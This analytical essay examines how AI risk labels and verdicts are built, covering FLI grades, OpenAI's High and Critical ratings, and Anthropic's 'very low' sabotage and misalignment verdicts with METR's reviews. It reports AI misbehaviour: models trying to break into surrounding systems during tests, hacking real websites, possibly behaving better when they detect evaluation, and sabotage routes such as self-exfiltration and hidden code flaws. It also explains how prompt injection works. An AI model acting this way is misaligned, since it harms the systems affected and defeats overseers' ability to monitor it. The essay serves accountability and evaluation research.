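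The lesson applies only partly to AI. Jüni and colleagues could compare the quality scores with measured treatment effects, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes to check an AI risk label against. That makes it harder to notice when the choice of scale has determined the answer.

### Two ratings of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute averages twice to produce its letter grades. For the summer 2026 edition, reviewers graded each company in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters into US grade points (a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0), averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

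Anthropic's C+ is an average of 2.66. Its domain grades range from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. In effect, good marks for publishing documents made up for poor marks on controlling very advanced systems. The institute ranks OpenAI, not Anthropic, first for risk assessment, but the letter grades don't show this because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ there.

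If the institute graded each company by its worst domain instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would get D+, Google DeepMind would get D, and the other six companies would all fail. Meta, which improved from a D to a D+ overall, would have the same grade as Mistral, which came last. An index meant to track companies' progress needs finer distinctions than that, so averaging suits it. Averaging is much less suitable for a reader who wants to know whether a company has a credible plan for keeping dangerous systems under control.

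Converting the scores to letters then adds threshold effects. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+. In the summer edition, OpenAI's score was 2.28, and the main table shows a fall to C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. The text accompanying the results in the summer edition still gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28.

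A drop of 0.03 could easily come from the reviewers. Between editions, two reviewers left and one joined, and the institute added two indicators. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, one reviewer marking OpenAI down by a third of a grade in one domain would have lowered its overall score by about 0.008. Two such changes would have taken it below 2.30, the minimum for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

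The published letter grades are consistent with rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B− and raised xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) to a D−. Only one company would then have failed, instead of the three that the institute reports among its key findings.

A more detailed rating has different weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the commitments in 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria in four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two more checked the results for consistency. The final score is a weighted average in which each dimension counts for a quarter.

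Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Each company led in two dimensions, so the ranking depends on the rule used to combine them. The table shows the published scores and the scores two other rules would give. A geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four scores) lowers the overall score of a company with uneven results, relative to a simple average.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
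|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| **Equal-weight average (published)** | **34%** | **33%** |
| Worst dimension | 21% | 28% |
| Geometric mean | 32.4% | 33.0% |

OpenAI would come first under either alternative. It would also come first under the original method if the weight on governance were cut from 25% to less than about 19%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. Facts about the companies can't settle which weight is right.

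Individual judgements also matter. If all the criteria had equal weight, moving one from 25% to 50% would change the total by about 0.4 points, so three such changes could reverse the order at the top. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about the boundary between 25% and 50%. Unlike the institute, they publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a critic can dispute a particular one. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

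Some differences between the two ratings have nothing to do with the combination rule. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their decision to score only explicit commitments in the policies, whereas other ratings also consider things like research output and system cards.

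For a few criteria, Stelling and colleagues take a company's best score among several approaches. A company that doesn't test rigorously itself can still get full marks if it has outsiders do so. Taking the best score is right here because either approach is enough to achieve the objective, whereas a worst-category rule is right when every part has to work.

### One label or a profile of scores

A developer or reviewer could avoid the problem by publishing the category scores without an overall label. The best argument for this is that readers have different needs. A bank's security team may care a lot about a model's cybersecurity level and hardly at all about its persuasion level, so an overall label can't serve both that team and an election regulator. Separate scores also show changes that an overall label would hide, such as a second category reaching Medium. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI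 also argued that separate categories made it easier to design protections for a specific danger and reduced the need for broad restrictions on the whole model.

There are also good arguments for giving a single verdict. If a report has no overall verdict, readers will make up their own, and they may do it carelessly by counting the reassuring rows or remembering only the alarming one. Companies can also pick the row they like best. Anthropic and OpenAI could each truthfully advertise that they lead in two of the four dimensions Stelling and colleagues measured. A single ranking makes this harder. It is also easier to report, which matters if public ratings are meant to pressure companies to improve.

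OpenAI's current framework sets thresholds and safeguards separately for each category, but OpenAI has to release the model as a whole or not at all. If the safeguards are inadequate in one category, good results in the others don't make the model fit for release. The release decision therefore still follows the worst-category rule, even without an overall label.

For reports about severe risks, it is usually better to publish the profile with a label based on the worst category, and to state the combination rule. The label then matches the decision, and readers can check it. For company ratings, where no single weakness decides the overall judgment, an average is reasonable as long as the domain scores appear next to it and nobody treats a gap of 0.03 as important.

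When there is room for only a few words, naming the category that set the label recovers much of the lost information. "Medium" fits 15 profiles, but "Medium, for persuasion only" fits one, because the other three categories must then be Low. "Critical" fits 175 profiles, and "Critical, for cybersecurity only" fits 27. Adding the levels of the other three categories takes about a dozen more words and narrows the 27 to one.

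## One word for different kinds of claim: shown, not ruled out, or assumed

Naming the category behind a label tells readers which danger the developer means, but not how sure the developer is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in one sentence that Astra "reaches" the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. For cybersecurity, "reaches" means that OpenAI tested the model and concluded that it had crossed the threshold. For biology, OpenAI explains a few paragraphs later, it means that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and laboratory studies may still change this conclusion.

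A developer may apply the same label because it believes the model has crossed a threshold, because it can't rule that out, or because it assumes so as a precaution. The last two overlap, because a developer that can't rule something out will often act as if it were true. The first is easier to distinguish because it is a claim about what the model can do, while the others mostly describe the limits of the tests and how the developer responded to them.

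### From precaution to finding at OpenAI

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user, and treated it as High in biology. That level requires a model to give novices meaningful help, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do so. Many of its test results were close to those of earlier models. It scored no higher than its predecessor on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It did better than earlier models on questions about repairing laboratory protocols, but stayed below the median expert's 42%. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, also describes the agent's performance as similar to that of past models like o3.

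Outside specialists saw more of a change. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. OpenAI had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They were more doubtful about novices, who would still need practical skills and judgement. They also noted that some of the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

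None of the evaluations listed in the card had novices attempt anything with the agent's help. OpenAI relied instead on an assumption about the trend. It argued that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together bring a model to that level. This argument is reasonable, since a company that waited for one large jump might never react to gradual progress. But it means the label depended partly on the earlier models.

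OpenAI repeated the reasoning almost word for word when it released GPT-5 the following month.

The case for the first High rating in cybersecurity was more structured. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It paired each skill with a benchmark and set a "canary threshold" for each. A model with High capability ought to pass all three, so failing any of them is a reason to rule High out. OpenAI calls passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because the benchmarks don't include a hardened target whose defenders might notice the attack and stop it.

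GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 trials, so even an unreliable model could pass. The two models performed equally well on professional-level hacking puzzles.

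On the third benchmark, CVE-Bench, in which models attack web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap between the models was about three attempts out of 102. If that gap decided whether the model passed, the result could easily have been due to chance, although the improvement on simulated networks was much larger.

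Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran its own challenges on a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model succeeded 86% of the time at attacking networks, 72% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% at evading defences. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although Irregular ran it with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the longer, multi-stage scenarios in another Irregular benchmark. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High rating "a conservative deployment posture". That description is fair, because the rating reflects how cautiously OpenAI released the model and does not establish whether it could carry out a large attack.

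Six months later Astra went through two of these statuses in less than four weeks, while the word "Critical" stayed the same and only the verbs around it changed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. It had only a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, and it gave no scores. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra did meet it. By then it had seen the model do the kind of thing the threshold describes, which it had not seen with ChatGPT agent and novices.

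The difference affects what OpenAI has committed to do. OpenAI's framework gives examples of what its Safety Advisory Group can decide, and "not ruled out" isn't among them. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, which fits Astra's position in early August fairly well. If a model actually has Critical capability, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A reader of the August announcement couldn't tell from "cannot rule out" whether that rule was in force. OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra.

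### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic took a similar precaution before OpenAI did. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a package of stricter protections against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had ruled out that its earlier models had crossed the corresponding capability threshold, but could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

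ASL-3 is a better label for this situation than "High" because it names a set of protections. Anthropic had put those protections in place, so the label would still be correct if the model later turned out to be less capable than feared. But a reader who takes ASL-3 as a grade of danger will still be misled.

According to Samadi's account of the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, Anthropic ran biological-risk evaluations for both ASL-3 and the next level up and made a preliminary assessment. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company applies its policy, then determined that ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate. The officer judged that the safeguards suit the evidence so far, which doesn't establish that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Someone who sees only "ASL-3" won't know that the assessment was preliminary or that Opus 4 got the same level by a different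 route.

Anthropic's newer thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, describe what a model can do, so they have the same ambiguity as OpenAI's levels. The ambiguity also affects negative verdicts, such as Anthropic's hesitant one on Mythos 5 and CB-2. OpenAI wrote that it could "rule out" High in self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a strong claim. Its conclusion that Astra need not be treated as Critical in biology is weaker. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four relevant tests, but OpenAI had only just introduced three of them and said that setting their thresholds was difficult. It relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

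### With and without safeguards

A label can also leave unclear whether it describes the model before or after mitigations. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says in one place that it is treating the model as "High capability" in biology and in another as "High risk". These ought to be different claims, because a filter lowers the risk without changing the capability.

A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly, which makes its capability hard to measure. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds. For the tests of Astra's High-level capability in biology, OpenAI instead counted each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what the model could have scored. The table shows how much this changed the results.

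| Test | Indicative threshold | Score without adjustment | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Repairing published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Repairing unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With the adjustment, Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests. Without it, Astra is above on only two, because it falls below on the test of practical knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so the scores work out at 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and six mistakes. Astra was right on 86% of the questions it answered fully, so it would probably have passed the 80% threshold if it had answered them all fully, unless it refused the hardest ones. OpenAI also suspects that this test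 and the one on unpublished protocols have become too easy to be informative, and it may retire both. The evidence for its decision to treat Astra as High in biology is therefore somewhat weaker than "three out of four" suggests.

When refusals count as correct, training a model to refuse more makes it safer but can also raise its score for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of these scores to its safety training, not new ability. A reader comparing Astra's adjusted scores with an older model's could easily mistake what is mostly an increase in refusals for a large gain in biology knowledge.

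Developers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing results both with and without safeguards, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, for example because someone bypassed them or stole the model. Results with safeguards show whether they work. A model with weak safeguards may look safe only because it isn't very capable, and the weakness will matter when the developer reuses those safeguards on a stronger successor. Another model may refuse every dangerous request, but that doesn't show how much damage someone could do by bypassing its safeguards.

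Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 45%. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, while o1 and Gemini each complied with fewer than 15%. So o1 would look like GPT-4o under a label that covered only knowledge, and like Gemini under one that covered only compliance.

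The experiment works better as an illustration than as a safety rating. Bowen and colleagues didn't have versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They also call their cut-offs between safe and unsafe arbitrary.

One objection is that detailed results could help attackers by showing them which models are worth attacking and where the defences are weak. For this reason, OpenAI left some details out of its public account of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. But a developer can publish how often attacks succeed without explaining how the attacks work.

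Anthropic did something like this for Sonnet 4.6. The model's card covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent processes for its user, such as a web page. According to Samadi, Anthropic gave attack success rates with and without safeguards for coding, computer use and web browsing, and for different numbers of attempts.

How effective a safeguard looks can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a filter cuts an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 1% per attempt, it halves the risk from a single attempt. But over 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from about 98% to 87%. A developer could truthfully publish either pair of numbers, and readers would form opposite impressions of the filter. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of Astra, which the model passes only if it resists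 every attempt the attacker is allowed.

Samadi warns that readers who see only the results with safeguards may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it. Readers can also make the reverse mistake. In a test based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI noted beside the result that the models had no cyber safeguards during the test, so the figures don't describe normal use. Without that note, customers might think Sol was attacking other people's computers more than half the time.

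### What precautionary labels gain and lose

Developers have good reason to label a model before the evidence is complete. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better prompting or tools could bring out abilities that the testers missed. A company that waited for proof might get it only after customers, including malicious ones, had been using the model for months. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that other developers copy OpenAI's decision to class ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

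Astra is the clearest example of the benefit. OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to act, so it began tightening security and monitoring 25 days before it announced that the model was Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion, it would have kept weaker controls in place while developing a model that could break into well-defended systems.

Readers can't tell from the label alone whether a risk was found or assumed as a precaution. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quoted words come from the sentence in which OpenAI says it does not have definitive evidence that the model could do this. The article's "could potentially" conveys some of that uncertainty, but the headline presents the risk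 as something OpenAI had found. Fortune (2025) was more careful, keeping OpenAI's description of the rating as a "precautionary approach" and reporting that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, had said the evidence wasn't definitive.

Many customers can ignore the distinction, because they get the same safeguards either way. It matters much more to a government official who has to estimate how many people can now make a biological weapon. If a study had shown that novices could do it with an AI model's help, that official would have an urgent problem, whereas if a company simply couldn't rule it out, the official would have a reason to commission the study.

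The distinction also gets lost when companies refer back to their own labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduces the model as the first general-purpose one with "mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity", which describes the safeguards without claiming that the model needed them. In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. Sol may have earned that rating on its own results. But readers would naturally assume that the previous models also included GPT-5.3-Codex, even though OpenAI had said in February that it had no definitive evidence that this model reached the threshold.

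Repeated use may also weaken the word. Since July 2025 OpenAI has treated ChatGPT agent, the GPT-5 models and Astra as High in biology. A label that every major release receives doesn't help readers tell those releases apart. If a laboratory study showed next year that a model enables novices to create a known biological threat, the correct label would still be "High", which readers have already seen many times. "Critical" wouldn't fit, because it refers to novel threats or to production without human help. None of these documents contains evidence on whether readers have started to ignore "High".

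A company that has already applied the safeguards may also feel less pressure to find out whether the model needs them. It still has some incentive to check, since a reassuring study would let it relax restrictions that annoy legitimate biologists. OpenAI has run laboratory studies on earlier models and says that more such studies could change its view of Astra. But its rating is still precautionary more than a year after the first precautionary High in biology.

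### Adding a status tag

A short tag after the label would fix most of this. It needs to state the evidential status and the mitigation state. Astra's two ratings would then look like this:

> Cybersecurity: Critical, shown; tested with access that ordinary customers do not get.
>
> Biology and chemistry: High, not ruled out; refusals counted as correct answers.

ChatGPT agent's tag would be "High, assumed; tested mainly with refusals removed". Tags like this fit in a headline table, and a journalist who copied the whole line would have trouble presenting the biology rating as something the tests had shown.

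The three statuses need rules, or companies will choose whichever sounds best. "Shown" should require evidence that the model can do what the threshold describes, or something very close to it. A developer that writes "not ruled out" should be able to name the test that used to rule the capability out and no longer does, as OpenAI could for GPT-5.3-Codex. "Assumed" covers the remaining cases, such as a model that gets a label because its predecessor had it, and the developer should give the reason. Dates help when the status changes quickly, as in "Critical, not ruled out on 7 August, shown on 1 September".

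Tags would also make it easier to withdraw a precaution. If laboratory studies found that Astra gives novices little real help, OpenAI could cite them as its reason for removing "High, not ruled out". Removing a plain "High" would look like retracting an established finding, and critics might reasonably suspect commercial motives.

A tag still leaves out how likely the developer thinks it is that the model has the capability. "Not ruled out" would be accurate for GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and for Astra in early August, a few weeks before OpenAI concluded that it was Critical. A developer could use the tag whether it put the chance at 2% or 60%. A company with a rough probability in mind could add it to the tag in a few characters.

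## Whether the evidence supports the verdict: "very low" risk and its outside reviews

Even a label with the right status tag can rest on a poor argument. When Anthropic calls a risk "very low", readers may want to know whether the risk is that low, whether the published evidence shows it, and how confident Anthropic is. These questions can have different answers. For example, the risk could be very low even if the published argument for that verdict is weak.

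### Test results without an explanation

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results alongside reassuring conclusions but usually don't explain how they drew those conclusions from the results.

One of his examples is OpenAI's biology testing of its o3 model. OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, meaning it was becoming too easy to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched human experts or clearly beat them. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It didn't explain why these scores put o3 just below the threshold rather than above it, or what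 scores would have changed its conclusion.

In OpenAI's defense, the tests measured only part of what a novice would need, because someone with expert answers still has to carry out the laboratory work. Like the later cybersecurity benchmarks for GPT-5.3-Codex, they could rule out a capability but not establish it. "On the cusp" was also a warning, and OpenAI acted on it within months by treating ChatGPT agent as High. Publishing exactly where a model falls short could also help attackers. Stein-Perlman concedes in a footnote that some of the companies' puzzling practices might be justified, but adds that the companies don't explain why.

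The reply defends OpenAI's verdict better than the way OpenAI reported it. OpenAI could have used one sentence to say that the tests leave out practical skill and another to say what evidence would settle the matter, and neither would have helped an attacker. Stein-Perlman asks for little more than that.

Stein-Perlman also argues that companies often test their models badly and so underestimate them. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these cases because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The cases therefore don't show how common the problem is.

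According to Stein-Perlman, Meta was right to conclude that its model didn't have dangerous cyber capabilities, but its tests couldn't support that conclusion. A much more capable model would also have scored low on them.

Outsiders can check some of the companies' findings themselves on public models, as a commenter pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. They can do this only after a model's release, and usually only with the safeguards on, but such checks mattered a lot in the reviews of Anthropic's verdicts.

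### Sabotage risk: "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic has since published much longer arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act against Anthropic's intentions in a way that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. They considered nine routes to catastrophe, including deliberately poor safety research, hidden flaws in code, and a model copying itself out of the company's control, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

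Their main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' capabilities and dangers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated the main claims on three scales: whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. Only the third rating is about the risk itself rather than the published argument.

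METR agreed with the overall verdict and thought the evidence was strong enough to support it. It agreed only "mostly" with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It worried most that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning for testers to read. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

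METR's review also led Anthropic to strengthen the argument in its report before publishing it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues in the meantime.

In February 2026, Anthropic reached nearly the same verdict on its next major model, Claude Opus 4.6, calling its sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report's 11 February version, and METR reviewed a revised version in March.

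METR agreed with the verdict again, but its doubts about the argument had grown. It worried that Opus 4.6 might notice when someone was testing it and behave better, which would make the alignment tests less informative. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident in the verdict if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

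The lack of dramatic demonstrations is fairly good evidence about capability, because many users try hard to find out what a new model can do and like to publicise it. The lack of incidents is weaker evidence about sabotage. If incidents happened at random at a steady rate, six weeks without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average rate as high as one every two weeks. Successful sabotage might also go unnoticed for much longer than six weeks. Developers also don't have this kind of evidence when they decide whether to release a model.

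### Automated research: a verdict METR accepted and an argument it didn't

In May 2026 METR published a review of a different "very low" verdict, from the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. If AI could do most of the work of top research teams, technology might advance too quickly for governments and companies to keep it safe, and AI itself might advance fastest. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even its entry-level researchers, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

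Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* treats this range as a significant problem. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Even if all 16 had given that answer, the survey couldn't have shown that the chance was very low.

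Five of the 16 participants chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may feel less free in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers suggested more risk, so any mistakes by the other 11 stayed in the results.

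One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR said the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

The survey's wording may also have influenced its results. Employees read in its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed the next safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these framing problems and the small sample minor. It was more concerned about whether respondents could judge such things, because its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers had made it doubt people's estimates of AI's effect on their work.

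METR's other objections would apply even to a perfect survey. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning of dangerous automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument that such automation wouldn't arrive earlier elsewhere.

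METR's ratings show that the argument fails in the step from capability to risk. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it marked itself "Uncertain" on whether the first point was enough to establish even that the risk was low. In its summary of the original review, METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would likely have disagreed with the verdict.

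METR accepted the verdict because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any risky field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared some useful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR didn't consider this sufficient either. So in May a reader had good reason to believe the verdict, but mostly because of evidence that wasn't in the report.

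METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement about the survey and updated its review on that assumption. It dropped one significant and one minor issue and rated Anthropic's presentation of the evidence as sufficient, but still concluded that the evidence was inadequate to establish the verdict. The correction fixed the count, but the remaining answers could still mean anything from 0% to 50%.

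METR's independence was limited because the terms of the pilot let Anthropic veto publication of the review. METR wants future arrangements to allow only redactions. Anthropic requested no redactions and let METR publish a clearly unfavourable review, which is good evidence that the veto power didn't soften it. METR was also free throughout to say publicly that it was doing a review, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

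By August Anthropic had a better kind of evidence. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on the August 2026 edition, describes a test called CoBench. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably handle. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff. The best model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses only internally, scored 62.8%. Critics can dispute the 85% threshold, but they know which result would change Anthropic's mind.

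### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's assessments of misalignment risk had been rising for months before the label changed. "Misalignment" here covers much the same risk as "sabotage" in the earlier documents. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic repeated this verdict for Opus 4.8. In June Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Sonnet 5 "very low", but higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July its executive summary for Opus 5 gave only "very low", but Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a fuller version, which says that the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

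The Opus 5 card didn't give the full argument. Anthropic relied mainly on the comparison with Fable 5, added that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies, and referred readers to the April assessment of Mythos Preview. Stein-Perlman had criticised a comparison of this kind in 2025, when Anthropic stressed that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4. That showed little about safety, because Opus 4 might have been dangerous too. The comparison for Opus 5 is better, since Anthropic had judged Fable 5 safe enough, but it depends on that earlier judgement being sound.

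Anthropic's August risk report, which came about three weeks after the Opus 5 card, put misalignment risk at "low". The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the same verdict. The table compares the verdicts.

| Date | Risk and systems covered | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
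| February 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low |
| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| July 2026 | Misaligned actions by Opus 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Help from Opus 5 with known chemical or biological weapons, after safeguards | Low but still not negligible |
| August 2026 | Misaligned actions by any Anthropic model | Low |
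| September 2026 | Misaligned actions by Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The verdicts on automated research and on weapons concern different dangers, so they aren't part of the same trend. The other verdicts are roughly comparable, with two differences. The July verdict covers one model, while the August verdict covers all of them, including the more capable Model 2. Both verdicts could be correct if Model 2 were riskier than Opus 5. Anthropic had also shortened its list of routes to catastrophe from nine to eight by dropping leaks that sabotage the developer. A shorter list should lower the verdict if it has any effect, so it can't explain the rise.

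In the September card, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes another remark from the August report, that Anthropic's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

Raising a risk verdict can be rational even when the argument for the old one still stands. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1% if it isn't. Someone who is 99% confident in the argument should put the risk at about 0.02%. If their confidence falls to 90%, they should put it at about 0.11%, more than five times as high, even though neither the models nor the argument has changed.

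The incidents are evidence about Anthropic's ability to notice trouble, so The Next Web seems to oversimplify when it concludes that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty and not to new evidence. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's troubles. The case for low risk depends partly on the argument that Anthropic would probably catch serious misbehaviour and limit the damage, and its failure to notice these incidents sooner is directly relevant to that argument.

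Most readers will hear only that the risk went up. Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), gives that impression, although the article mentions the cybersecurity incidents. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had found its newer models to be more dangerous, but its stated reason for the increase was that it trusted its assessment less.

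Mowshowitz accepts "low" as a minimum but doubts that the argument supported "very low". One of his reasons is that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as poisoning a model's training data, as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic has a partial defence. It uses that rating to justify leaving engineered misalignment out of the main analysis, so "very low" could still describe the remaining risk. But few readers would guess that the verdict left out a risk that Anthropic considered larger.

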